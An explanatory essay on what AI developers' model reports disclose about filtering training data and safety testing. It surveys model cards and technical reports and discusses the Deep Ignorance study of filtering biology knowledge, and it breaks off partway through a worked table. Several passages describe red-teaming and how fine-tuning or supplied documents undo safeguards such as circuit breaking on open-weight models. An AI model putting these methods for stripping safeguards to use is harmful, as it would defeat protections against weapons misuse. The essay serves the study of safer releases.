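# What AI Model Reports Should Disclose About Data Filtering and Safety Testing

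## What model reports are and what readers need from them

A model report is any document in which an AI developer describes how it built and tested a model. Companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish one when they release a model. They began doing so voluntarily, but legislators in the European Union and elsewhere have since made some of this disclosure compulsory. Customers read the reports to decide whether a model suits their work. Researchers and officials read them to learn what material the developer kept out of the training data and what happened when testers tried to get the model to do harm, which they can hardly find out any other way.

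### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

A technical report resembles an academic paper and covers a model's design, training and performance at length. A model card is a shorter, structured summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card covers the whole product. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US government's telecommunications agency, explains the wider scope by pointing out that a product often combines several models and that its effects also depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

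Google DeepMind uses different names for different kinds of report. In its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), it promised a short card for each model, a technical report for each model family, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the cards as "essential, summarized information" for developers.

Anthropic uses the terms "model card", "system card" and "model report" much more loosely. Its *Model reporting and information sharing* calls the Claude 2 document a model card. Its developer site lists the "Claude Opus 4.6 System Card" under "Model cards", and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) uses "Model Report" for web summaries of its system cards. The broad sense of "model report" is more useful, and it is close to the usage in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist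 for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

Whether a document is called a model card or a technical report is a poor guide to what it discloses. NTIA compared what several of these documents disclosed about training data. Meta's model card for LLaMA gave percentages by source, such as 67% from the web collection CCNet and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. The card for its successor, Llama 2, mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI published a longer technical report for GPT-4 but declined to describe how it had constructed the dataset. The BigScience project published a concise card for its model BLOOMZ and a separate card listing the datasets. NTIA complains that readers who find a gap in such a document cannot tell whether it results from a decision by executives or from the system itself.

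### Where the format came from

Two proposals from 2018 set the pattern for model reports. One, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), borrows from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It asks dataset creators to answer seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Filtering falls under preprocessing, where creators report whether they removed any items, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software they used.

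Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the researchers moved them into the other groups. After feedback from outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts. They acknowledged that a datasheet takes time to write and may expose its owner to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Developers of commercial models still face these problems.

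*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea of datasheets from data to models. It asked for one or two pages in nine sections, from basic details and intended use to caveats. It put the most emphasis on performance broken down by group, because earlier research had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. In the sample card for a smile detector, this breakdown showed that the detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups.

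Mitchell and colleagues were less strict about training data. They wanted as much detail about it as about the test data, but they accepted basic statistics where the data were proprietary, and they warned in their template that the section "may not be possible to provide in practice". Later frameworks have continued to treat training data separately from evaluation. In *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the model card covers evaluation, risks and mitigations, while a data card describes how the data were prepared from start to finish, partly so that others can reproduce the process.

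### One model from data to release

Both proposals used small, specialised systems as examples. A current general-purpose model passes through more stages, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is short enough to follow through all of them. Deep Think is a reasoning model that tests several hypotheses in parallel.

The first stage to describe is data collection. Google DeepMind lists public web documents, code, images, audio and video as data for pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training. A developer could add each source's share of the data, the dates of the data and how its web crawler behaves. *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, quotes a passage from the Claude 4 system card that gives March 2025 as the date of Anthropic's internet data and describes a crawler that follows the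 instructions websites post for crawlers.

The developer then filters the data. A pretraining data filter removes documents by keyword, by source or with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Google DeepMind describes this step in one sentence, which lists the removal of duplicates, "safety filtering" and quality filtering. Anthropic's summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, published thirteen months later, gives no more detail, mentioning only cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". A fuller account would cover what the filter was meant to catch, how much it removed, what it missed and what it removed by mistake.

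Google DeepMind names the chips and software used in training and the model's general architecture. It also discloses that it gave the model a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems. Deep Think scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). A careful reader will ask about contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, because a model trained on the answers can score well without solving the problems. The card gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff. That is relevant evidence for a 2025 competition, but it does not rule out that test problems entered the training data with the curated solutions. The company does describe a precaution for some of its internal safety tests; testers share only general findings with the team building the model and keep the prompts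 to themselves.

Much of the card covers safety testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI playing a user tries over several messages to talk Claude into breaking its rules on elections. Google DeepMind reports using specialist human teams and automated attackers. It also ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 13 of 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones.

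Such a score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In a worked example with made-up numbers, McCaslin and colleagues show one model averaging 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Readers also need a baseline to interpret the score, meaning a comparison score from human experts or an earlier model. Google DeepMind uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for Deep Think's content-safety tests and reports the main text result as a change of −16.3%. Readers can tell that the newer model did better, but not how often either model fails, because the table gives only differences.

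The last step is the release decision, which an internal Responsibility and Safety Council makes at Google DeepMind. The company had already defined a "critical capability level" for weapons of mass destruction, which a model reaches if it can give a poorly resourced actor significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Its testers concluded that Deep Think had enough knowledge to trigger the early warning for that level, but that they needed more study to decide whether it had reached the level. Google DeepMind released the model with extra safeguards and withheld details of the threat scenarios to avoid helping anyone carry them out. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers also record how long their staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement about them.

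The stakes of that decision are higher for an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards after release, but a developer cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded, so what it filtered out of the training data matters more.

### What a score of 62% needs

Readers of model reports may want to understand a claim, reproduce it, compare it with a claim about another model, or verify that it is true. A report can serve one of these purposes well and fail at the others. For example, a reader can roughly understand the hypothetical claim "The model scored 62% on a biology test," but can't reproduce, compare, or verify it without at least knowing which test was used and how it was run.

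A score of 62% on a virology test means very little without details of the test. If each question offers four options, a model that can answer half of them and guesses the rest will score about 62%. If the questions require a written laboratory procedure, the same score might be alarming. With 50 questions, 62% means 31 right answers, and sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 75%; with 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 59% to 65%. Readers also need a human baseline, since doctoral-level virologists might average 40% on this test, or 90%. They need to know whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on, because a model that refuses a third of the questions may be able to answer far more than its score suggests. Finally, McCaslin and colleagues ask which scores the developer would have taken as evidence for or against a dangerous capability,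 and whether it fixed them before running the test. All of this fits into a paragraph or two.

Reproducing it also requires the questions, the exact prompts, the tools, the limits on time and text, the settings that control randomness, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, and the grading instructions. Readers need access to the same version of the model too. McCaslin and colleagues admit that detail alone may not be enough, because developers often test private versions of their models using private software and questions.

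Suppose a rival company reports 58% on what looks like the same test. A reader can compare the two scores without seeing the questions, but needs to know that the test conditions matched, and often they don't. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. This made the benchmark harder, so scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. A mismatch matters less when the developer discloses it. Google DeepMind compared Deep Think's 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with much lower figures for other models, and noted that Deep Think's figure came from single attempts while the others, from an outside leaderboard, were the best of 32. That difference should favour the other models, so a reader can conclude that the gap is probably at least as large as it looks.

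No amount of detail from the developer can verify a report's claims. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity" of whoever writes it, and suggested outside audits as a complement. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets were never meant as proof of what a dataset contains. Somebody other than the developer has to run the test or inspect the records of the run to confirm the 62%, and has to search the training data to rule out contamination. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders do that search. McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation for details that are too hazardous to publish. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement in the report. The statement's value depends on what the body checked, since reading a test protocol,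 for example, does not confirm the score.

Even a verified score can come from a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer can meet their whole standard while reporting evaluations that are "highly flawed". Suppose the invented biology test asks only for textbook facts, and the developer publishes every question and setting and invites an institute to rerun it. The institute will get the same 62%, but the score will be weak evidence of whether the model could help a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment. Google DeepMind is rightly cautious about its own multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science, writing that the knowledge they test is necessary for severe harm but not sufficient. By that reasoning, a low score is some reassurance, and a high one is mostly a reason to run a harder test.

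## How technical reports describe the filtering of training data

Google DeepMind described the filtering of Deep Think's training data in one sentence, and many developers have written less. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text before training. They grouped the methods into eight strategies. They found no strategy mentioned for ten models, and too little detail to repeat the filtering for most of the others.

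### Eight strategies, and ten models with none

Stranisci and Hardmeier collected 47 reports from six leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. SuperGLUE and SQuAD rank older systems on language understanding, MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena cover newer chatbots, and the other two rank models on safety. The researchers searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "stereotype", and followed the references to 13 more papers. Those figures add up to 60, but the researchers give a total of 55 without explaining the difference. By "harmful" they mean harmful to groups vulnerable to discrimination, so they mainly looked for filters against hate speech and stereotypes, and much less for filters against content such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

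| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT: Wikipedia and a corpus of books, with no further checks |
| Document seeding | Let some signal on the web pick the pages | OpenWebText: pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times |
| Quality-based | Remove text that looks unlike trusted text | GPT-3: a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText |
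| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a program scores as toxic | The Pile: an open-source tool named profanity-check |
| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a word list or simple rule | C4, the dataset for Google's T5 |
| URL blacklist | Exclude whole websites | RefinedWeb, the dataset for Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Ask people to choose or label the data | ROOTS, the dataset for BLOOM: researchers at hackathons listed sites to crawl |
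| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini: "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies" |

Some of these strategies have little to do with harm. A developer who trains only on Wikipedia, or on pages that Reddit users liked, is choosing good text and hoping that this keeps bad text out. The last row, "safety policy", covers what a company objects to but not how the company finds it. Google may well have used one of the other strategies for Gemini; Stranisci and Hardmeier note elsewhere that it used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, during training. They also put Meta's Llama 3 under "safety policy", although Meta labelled toxic text without removing it and used the labels at a later stage.

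The ten models with no strategy, out of 37 in the researchers' table, are Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Amazon's Nova and Reka. Including Alpaca and Zephyr is slightly unfair because they are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining data of their own to filter. The other eight include several of the most widely used models of 2023 and 2024.

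Stranisci and Hardmeier also graded each model by whether its developer had released the filtering pipeline and the training data fully, partially or not at all. Most developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. The researchers name a few exceptions: Dolma, the dataset behind the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI; RedPajama; RefinedWeb; and C4, which is available in filtered and unfiltered versions. A reader can compare the two versions of C4 to see exactly what the filter removed.

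They describe a decline over time, in which the makers of early models such as BERT ignored harmful text, a middle generation filtered it and published the results, and current developers keep the details private. They credit the middle period to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. But their main example from that period, the C4 dataset, came out a year earlier, so the critique's influence is doubtful at least in that case. The decline itself is easier to believe, because newer developers often follow the datasheet and model card templates but describe filtering only in very general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", which names two broad types of method but no specific filter.

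### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-known of the ten, and OpenAI was unusually direct about why it withheld details. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model was trained on publicly available data, such as internet data, and on data OpenAI had licensed. It declines to give further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

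OpenAI promised to share more information with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it did not promise to publish their advice. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. It used published scaling laws to guess that the model had about 1.1 trillion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

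OpenAI's two reasons give some justification for withholding a full account of the dataset, since a rival could copy the recipe and a list of the most hazardous sources might help someone who wanted to find them. They are much weaker reasons for withholding how much text a filter removed or how often it was wrong. OpenAI was also willing to discuss the training data when it affected test scores. It disclosed that it had accidentally mixed parts of the benchmark BIG-bench into the data, and therefore left that benchmark out of its results. It also disclosed that it had trained on part of the training set of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. So it could evidently share some useful facts about the data without giving away the recipe. The European Union has since made a public summary of training data compulsory, but in 2023 OpenAI could decide for itself whether to publish one.

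### What filters remove along the way

A filter can remove things its developer did not mean to remove. To measure this, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. Each sample held about 103,000 pages. They used software to find people's names, then matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African-Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, two-thirds of which were of Western men.

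Stranisci and Hardmeier first discarded very short pages, requiring averages of at least five sentences and five words per sentence. Their 2025 preprint gave these limits only as "x" and "y", which shows how easily even a paper about documentation can omit a threshold.

They then rebuilt seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

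| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shutterstack" word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
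| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as model | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Both word lists and all three toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, but the effect was small. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would make up 21.2% after the Shutterstack list, the harshest of the five filters. For Perspective API, the gap between Western women and Western men comes to about four mentions in a sample with 22,000 mentions of Western women. The imbalance already present in the web text is far larger than what these filters added. However, the researchers applied the filters to single sentences, and a developer who discards a whole page over one bad word would remove more.

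The losses were also concentrated in certain occupations. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers filtered out "pornographic actor" more than any other occupation, although it was not among the five most common in the samples. Among post-colonial women, "model" was one of the five occupations most often filtered out, although it was not in the top five in the samples either. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing pornography is not necessarily bad, but they object that developers also remove text about particular groups of people and don't check for this.

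Different filters also catch different things. Matches with the Shutterstock list were mostly pornographic terms, while matches with HateBase concerned race and misogyny. One of HateBase's five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to", which must have flagged a lot of harmless biography. The classifiers also differed, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer who reports only that they used "a toxicity classifier" therefore omits most of what a reader needs to predict its effects.

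The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men and were poor at removing harmful text. The one modelled on OpenWebText discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so their share of the text rose by about a quarter. The one modelled on Wikipedia discarded 15% of sentences and kept about nine in ten of the flagged ones (the researchers give 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text). A developer that relies on quality filtering to clean up its data may slightly increase the proportion of harmful text.

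This experiment counts only people with Wikidata entries, which favour Western men, and it misses people whom a page describes without naming. The researchers did not train any models on the filtered text, so nobody knows whether a shift of a fraction of a percentage point changes how a model behaves. However, Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. That matters to a customer who wants to use the model to moderate content.

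Developers are best placed to report such effects because they have the data from before and after filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier had to rebuild the filters and guess at a suitable test corpus, which they could do only for published filters. Outsiders can't do the same for a company's private classifier.

### Filtering claims in 2025 and 2026

The newest models in the survey date from 2024. Since then, some developers have begun to describe filters aimed at dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For this, it reused filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to catch material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

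| Report | Material removed | Method | Amount | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Weapons filters from GPT-4o | None given with the claim | None given with the claim |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Duplicates, low-quality text, unspecified unsafe material | "Safety filtering" | None | None |
| Anthropic, summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | Duplicates, otherwise unspecified | "Deduplication and classification" | None | None |
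| Reflection AI, Beam (2026) | Duplicates, personal data, "not safe for work" content | Automated filtering | None for the safety filter | None for the safety filter |

OpenAI's claim is the most informative of the four because it includes the filter's main target and origin. But a filter that worked well on GPT-4o's data might miss more hazardous text, or remove more harmless text by mistake, when reused for gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text with a focus on science, technology and coding, where ordinary and hazardous biology are likely to appear close together.

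*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, reports that the company "downsampled" several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, meaning that it used roughly half as much of them. Downsampling was separate from the weapons filter and reduced harmless and hazardous biology alike, so readers still can't tell how many documents the filter caught. The model card's account of pretraining doesn't mention the halving. The card does give the larger model's computing time, 2.1 million GPU-hours, so OpenAI was clearly more open about hardware and computing than it had been with GPT-4.

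Beam is the first open-weight model from the start-up Reflection AI. In the introduction to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company claims to have filtered "harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information) from the pretraining data. The report's section on safety filtering lists only the removal of duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and adds that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". This section does not show that Reflection AI removed material on biological weapons, though a reader of the introduction might reasonably assume that it had. The remark about future filtering suggests that the company had no filter designed for that purpose.

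Reflection AI discloses much more about its quality filters than about its safety filter. It started with 111 trillion tokens of English and technical web text. Removing duplicates left 52.7 trillion, simple rules cut that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. The company also gives error rates for the program that finds blank or badly faded pages in scanned documents. Of the pages the program flagged, 98.2% were blank or badly faded (its precision). It caught 96.5% of all such pages (its recall) and wrongly discarded 0.06% of clean pages. Readers would want the same figures for the safety filter, and the company clearly knows how to produce them, although hazardous text is harder to define than a blank page.

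Reflection AI also measured a side effect of the MassiveWeb filters, a standard set of rules that many developers use to clean web text. It applied them to the technical web pages it had chosen for Beam. They would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each technical field, about 1.8 trillion in all. The test is somewhat circular, since the company had picked those pages by its own standard of quality, but it is still a good example of the reporting that Stranisci and Hardmeier ask for. The company had a commercial reason to run the test, because losing good mathematics and code makes a model worse. Developers have less incentive to look for side effects that harm other people.

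Other reports document filtering more fully. For Dolma, the Allen Institute released its toxicity classifier and tested it on different dialects of English, which is a direct check on whose writing the filter might exclude. Reflection AI, a competitor, adopted the framework from the institute's more recent work on Olmo 3 for deciding how often to repeat high-quality documents. It could not have done so if the institute had written only that it "prioritised quality".

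### What "we filtered harmful content" tells a reader

A reader can infer from this sentence that the developer ran some procedure meant to remove some material before training. This is slightly useful because others may later be able to show that a specific public claim was false, and a report that names biology as a target, as OpenAI's does, at least shows that the developer considered the risk.

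Readers can't tell from the word "harmful" alone which harms the developer had in mind. Stranisci and Hardmeier use it to refer to discrimination, OpenAI's use covers weapons, and Reflection AI seems to mean mostly sexual content. Even after choosing which harms to filter, developers have to distinguish text that discusses a harm from text that promotes it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts harmful web pages into "topical" and "toxic" according to their intent. A word list would probably remove both a history of chemical warfare and a guide to making nerve gas, because they share much of their vocabulary.

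A claim about pretraining data also does not cover every stage at which a model learns. Reflection AI trained Beam in a later phase, which it calls midtraining, on data that included science and "other niche knowledge". Its filtering claim concerns the pretraining data. If a developer removes a topic from the pretraining data and reintroduces it in midtraining, the claim about pretraining is still true.

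Even when a developer reports how many documents its filter removed, readers can't tell from that total how well the filter worked. Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents includes 1,000 with dangerous instructions, and the filter catches 900 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents. The developer could report removing about 101,000 documents, although fewer than one in a hundred of them was dangerous and 100 dangerous ones are still in the data. A filter that caught all 1,000, or none, could have removed about the same number. To show how well the filter worked, the developer would need to check a sample of documents by hand, including some that the filter let through, and publish how often it misses dangerous documents and how often it removes harmless ones.

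Even with a filter that has low error rates, the model might still learn the dangerous material. It could learn it from the 100 remaining documents or piece it together from harmless textbooks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology, including a version it had deliberately fine-tuned to be more dangerous, and concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for "High" capability. Because these tests covered only the finished model, they can't show how much of the result is due to the filter. To find that out, a developer has to train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two. Deep Ignorance, a paper on filtering biology data, made this comparison.

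## Deep Ignorance: a safety filter documented from start to finish

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data, trained language models with and without the filter, and published almost every step. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to find out whether keeping dangerous facts out of a model's training data makes it safer to release than adding a safeguard after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can undo such safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

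EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* also reviewed what commercial developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published about similar filters. None had given precise details about what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. In a blog post on the study, EleutherAI attributes this silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI had less to lose by being open. It was also filtering a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it could publish more than a company that filters real weapons material.

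### From 410 million documents to a filtered dataset

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology that is fairly harmless in itself but that someone might need to learn before working on a weapon. To measure it, they used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Its creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter was meant to remove text that resembles the proxy papers and keep text that resembles the general ones. This target is much more exact than "harmful content", but the researchers admit that they borrowed it from the benchmark and avoided the harder question of where a company should draw the line.

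The filter begins with a blocklist. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, pick out technical terms from the proxy papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

Even this account contains small inconsistencies. The main text gives 24,453 as the number of papers that supplied the terms, while an appendix gives 15,231. The lower figure is more plausible because the researchers set some papers aside for testing. The paper also describes the cut-off as "two or more" terms in one place and "more than two" in another, but the researchers released their filtering code, so readers can look up the exact rule.

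Documents with enough blocked terms go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called ModernBERT-Large. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web documents that Llama had labelled.

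The classifier splits a long document into chunks and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set a very cautious threshold of 0.0105 and removed a document if any chunk scored above it. This threshold removed 4.96% of the documents in the later phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2.02%. If a developer named the classifier but not the threshold, readers' estimates of the amount removed could be off by a factor of more than two.

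O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a final "annealing" phase used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. (Reflection AI calls this phase midtraining.) The study concentrates on two versions of the filter:

| Version | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Blocklist alone, 9.36% removed |
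| Weak filter | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | Blocklist, then classifier, 4.96% removed |

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, so 8.42% is roughly 35 million. In the weak version, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science in the data about the same. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse on biology questions simply because it was trained on less science overall.

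Running both stages of the filter on both training phases would add only 0.83% to the computing operations needed for training, and the weak version added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from having Llama models label and rewrite examples, which a developer wouldn't need to repeat for the next model. The filter's share is larger when measured in GPU time. The full filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one model. The operation count leaves out idle GPU time and the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, so a developer deciding whether to copy the method would want both figures.

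### What the control model adds

To measure the filter's effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained a control model on the unfiltered data. It had the same design, number of parameters (6.9 billion) and amount of training text as the filtered models, so any consistent difference in their scores should come from the change in the data.

The researchers also had to fix the benchmark. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models could all answer the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions, which left 868. They also built a "cloze" version of 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options together. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

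| Model | Repaired multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered control | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Comparing the weak-filter model with the control shows that the filter lowered the score by only 9 points. Without the control's score, a reader might have compared the weak-filter model's 34.0% with the 64.6% that Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores on the same questions, and credited the filter with a drop of about 31 points. The other 22 points are unrelated to the filter, and probably arise because O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on far less text than Meta did.

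EleutherAI describes the filtered models' performance as close to random chance, which is true of the cloze test, but on the multiple-choice test the weak-filter model kept about half of the control's advantage over guessing. Some of this may be real knowledge that the filter missed. The researchers suspect that models can also learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would raise scores without any knowledge of biology. They ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored badly because they were unused to the format. When they gave the control and the weak-filter model extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap stayed the same.

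The filters did little damage to the model's other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's average score is higher than the control's almost entirely because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The control's LAMBADA score is 47.1% in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another, so the improvement may well be noise.

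### Attacks on the filtered models

Benchmark scores measure a model as released, but an attacker can change an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the benchmark's questions came from the same papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered control.

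For comparison, the researchers added circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard scrambles the model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers undid it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

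O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't very many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper-resistance" and not "tamper-robustness", and hopes that resistance is enough against attackers who lack data.

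The filter failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the control when given it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

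This is a serious limitation for any model that can search the web. The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model may add little. I expect that to be true for a simple fact, but less so for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow alone.

The weakness could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users, such as biologists, access to a database of the removed knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

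How well filtering works also depends on the type of harm. O'Brien and colleagues ran similar attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. That filter made the model only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and considerably easier to manipulate with prompts full of examples. They think filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance. A developer therefore can't cite their results in support of a filter against hate speech.

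The results also don't show what would happen in a much larger model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual tokens to remove medical content became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filter slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. But that is still a small model, so a developer of a large one would need to run its own comparison.

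### Why error rates matter

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on labelled documents. Its recall was about 98%, but its precision was only 58% on one test set and 44% on another, so around half of what it flagged was harmless. Precision would be lower on the web, where proxy documents are much rarer than in the test sets.

The researchers didn't measure the filters' errors on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the fall in benchmark scores that the filters caught most of the text they were meant to remove, but concede that false positives were probably common. When they read a small sample of removed documents, the false positives they found included articles on the economic effects of COVID-19 and a text about monitoring droughts.

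An example shows why these rates matter. Suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, 1 million of them hazardous. Its filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
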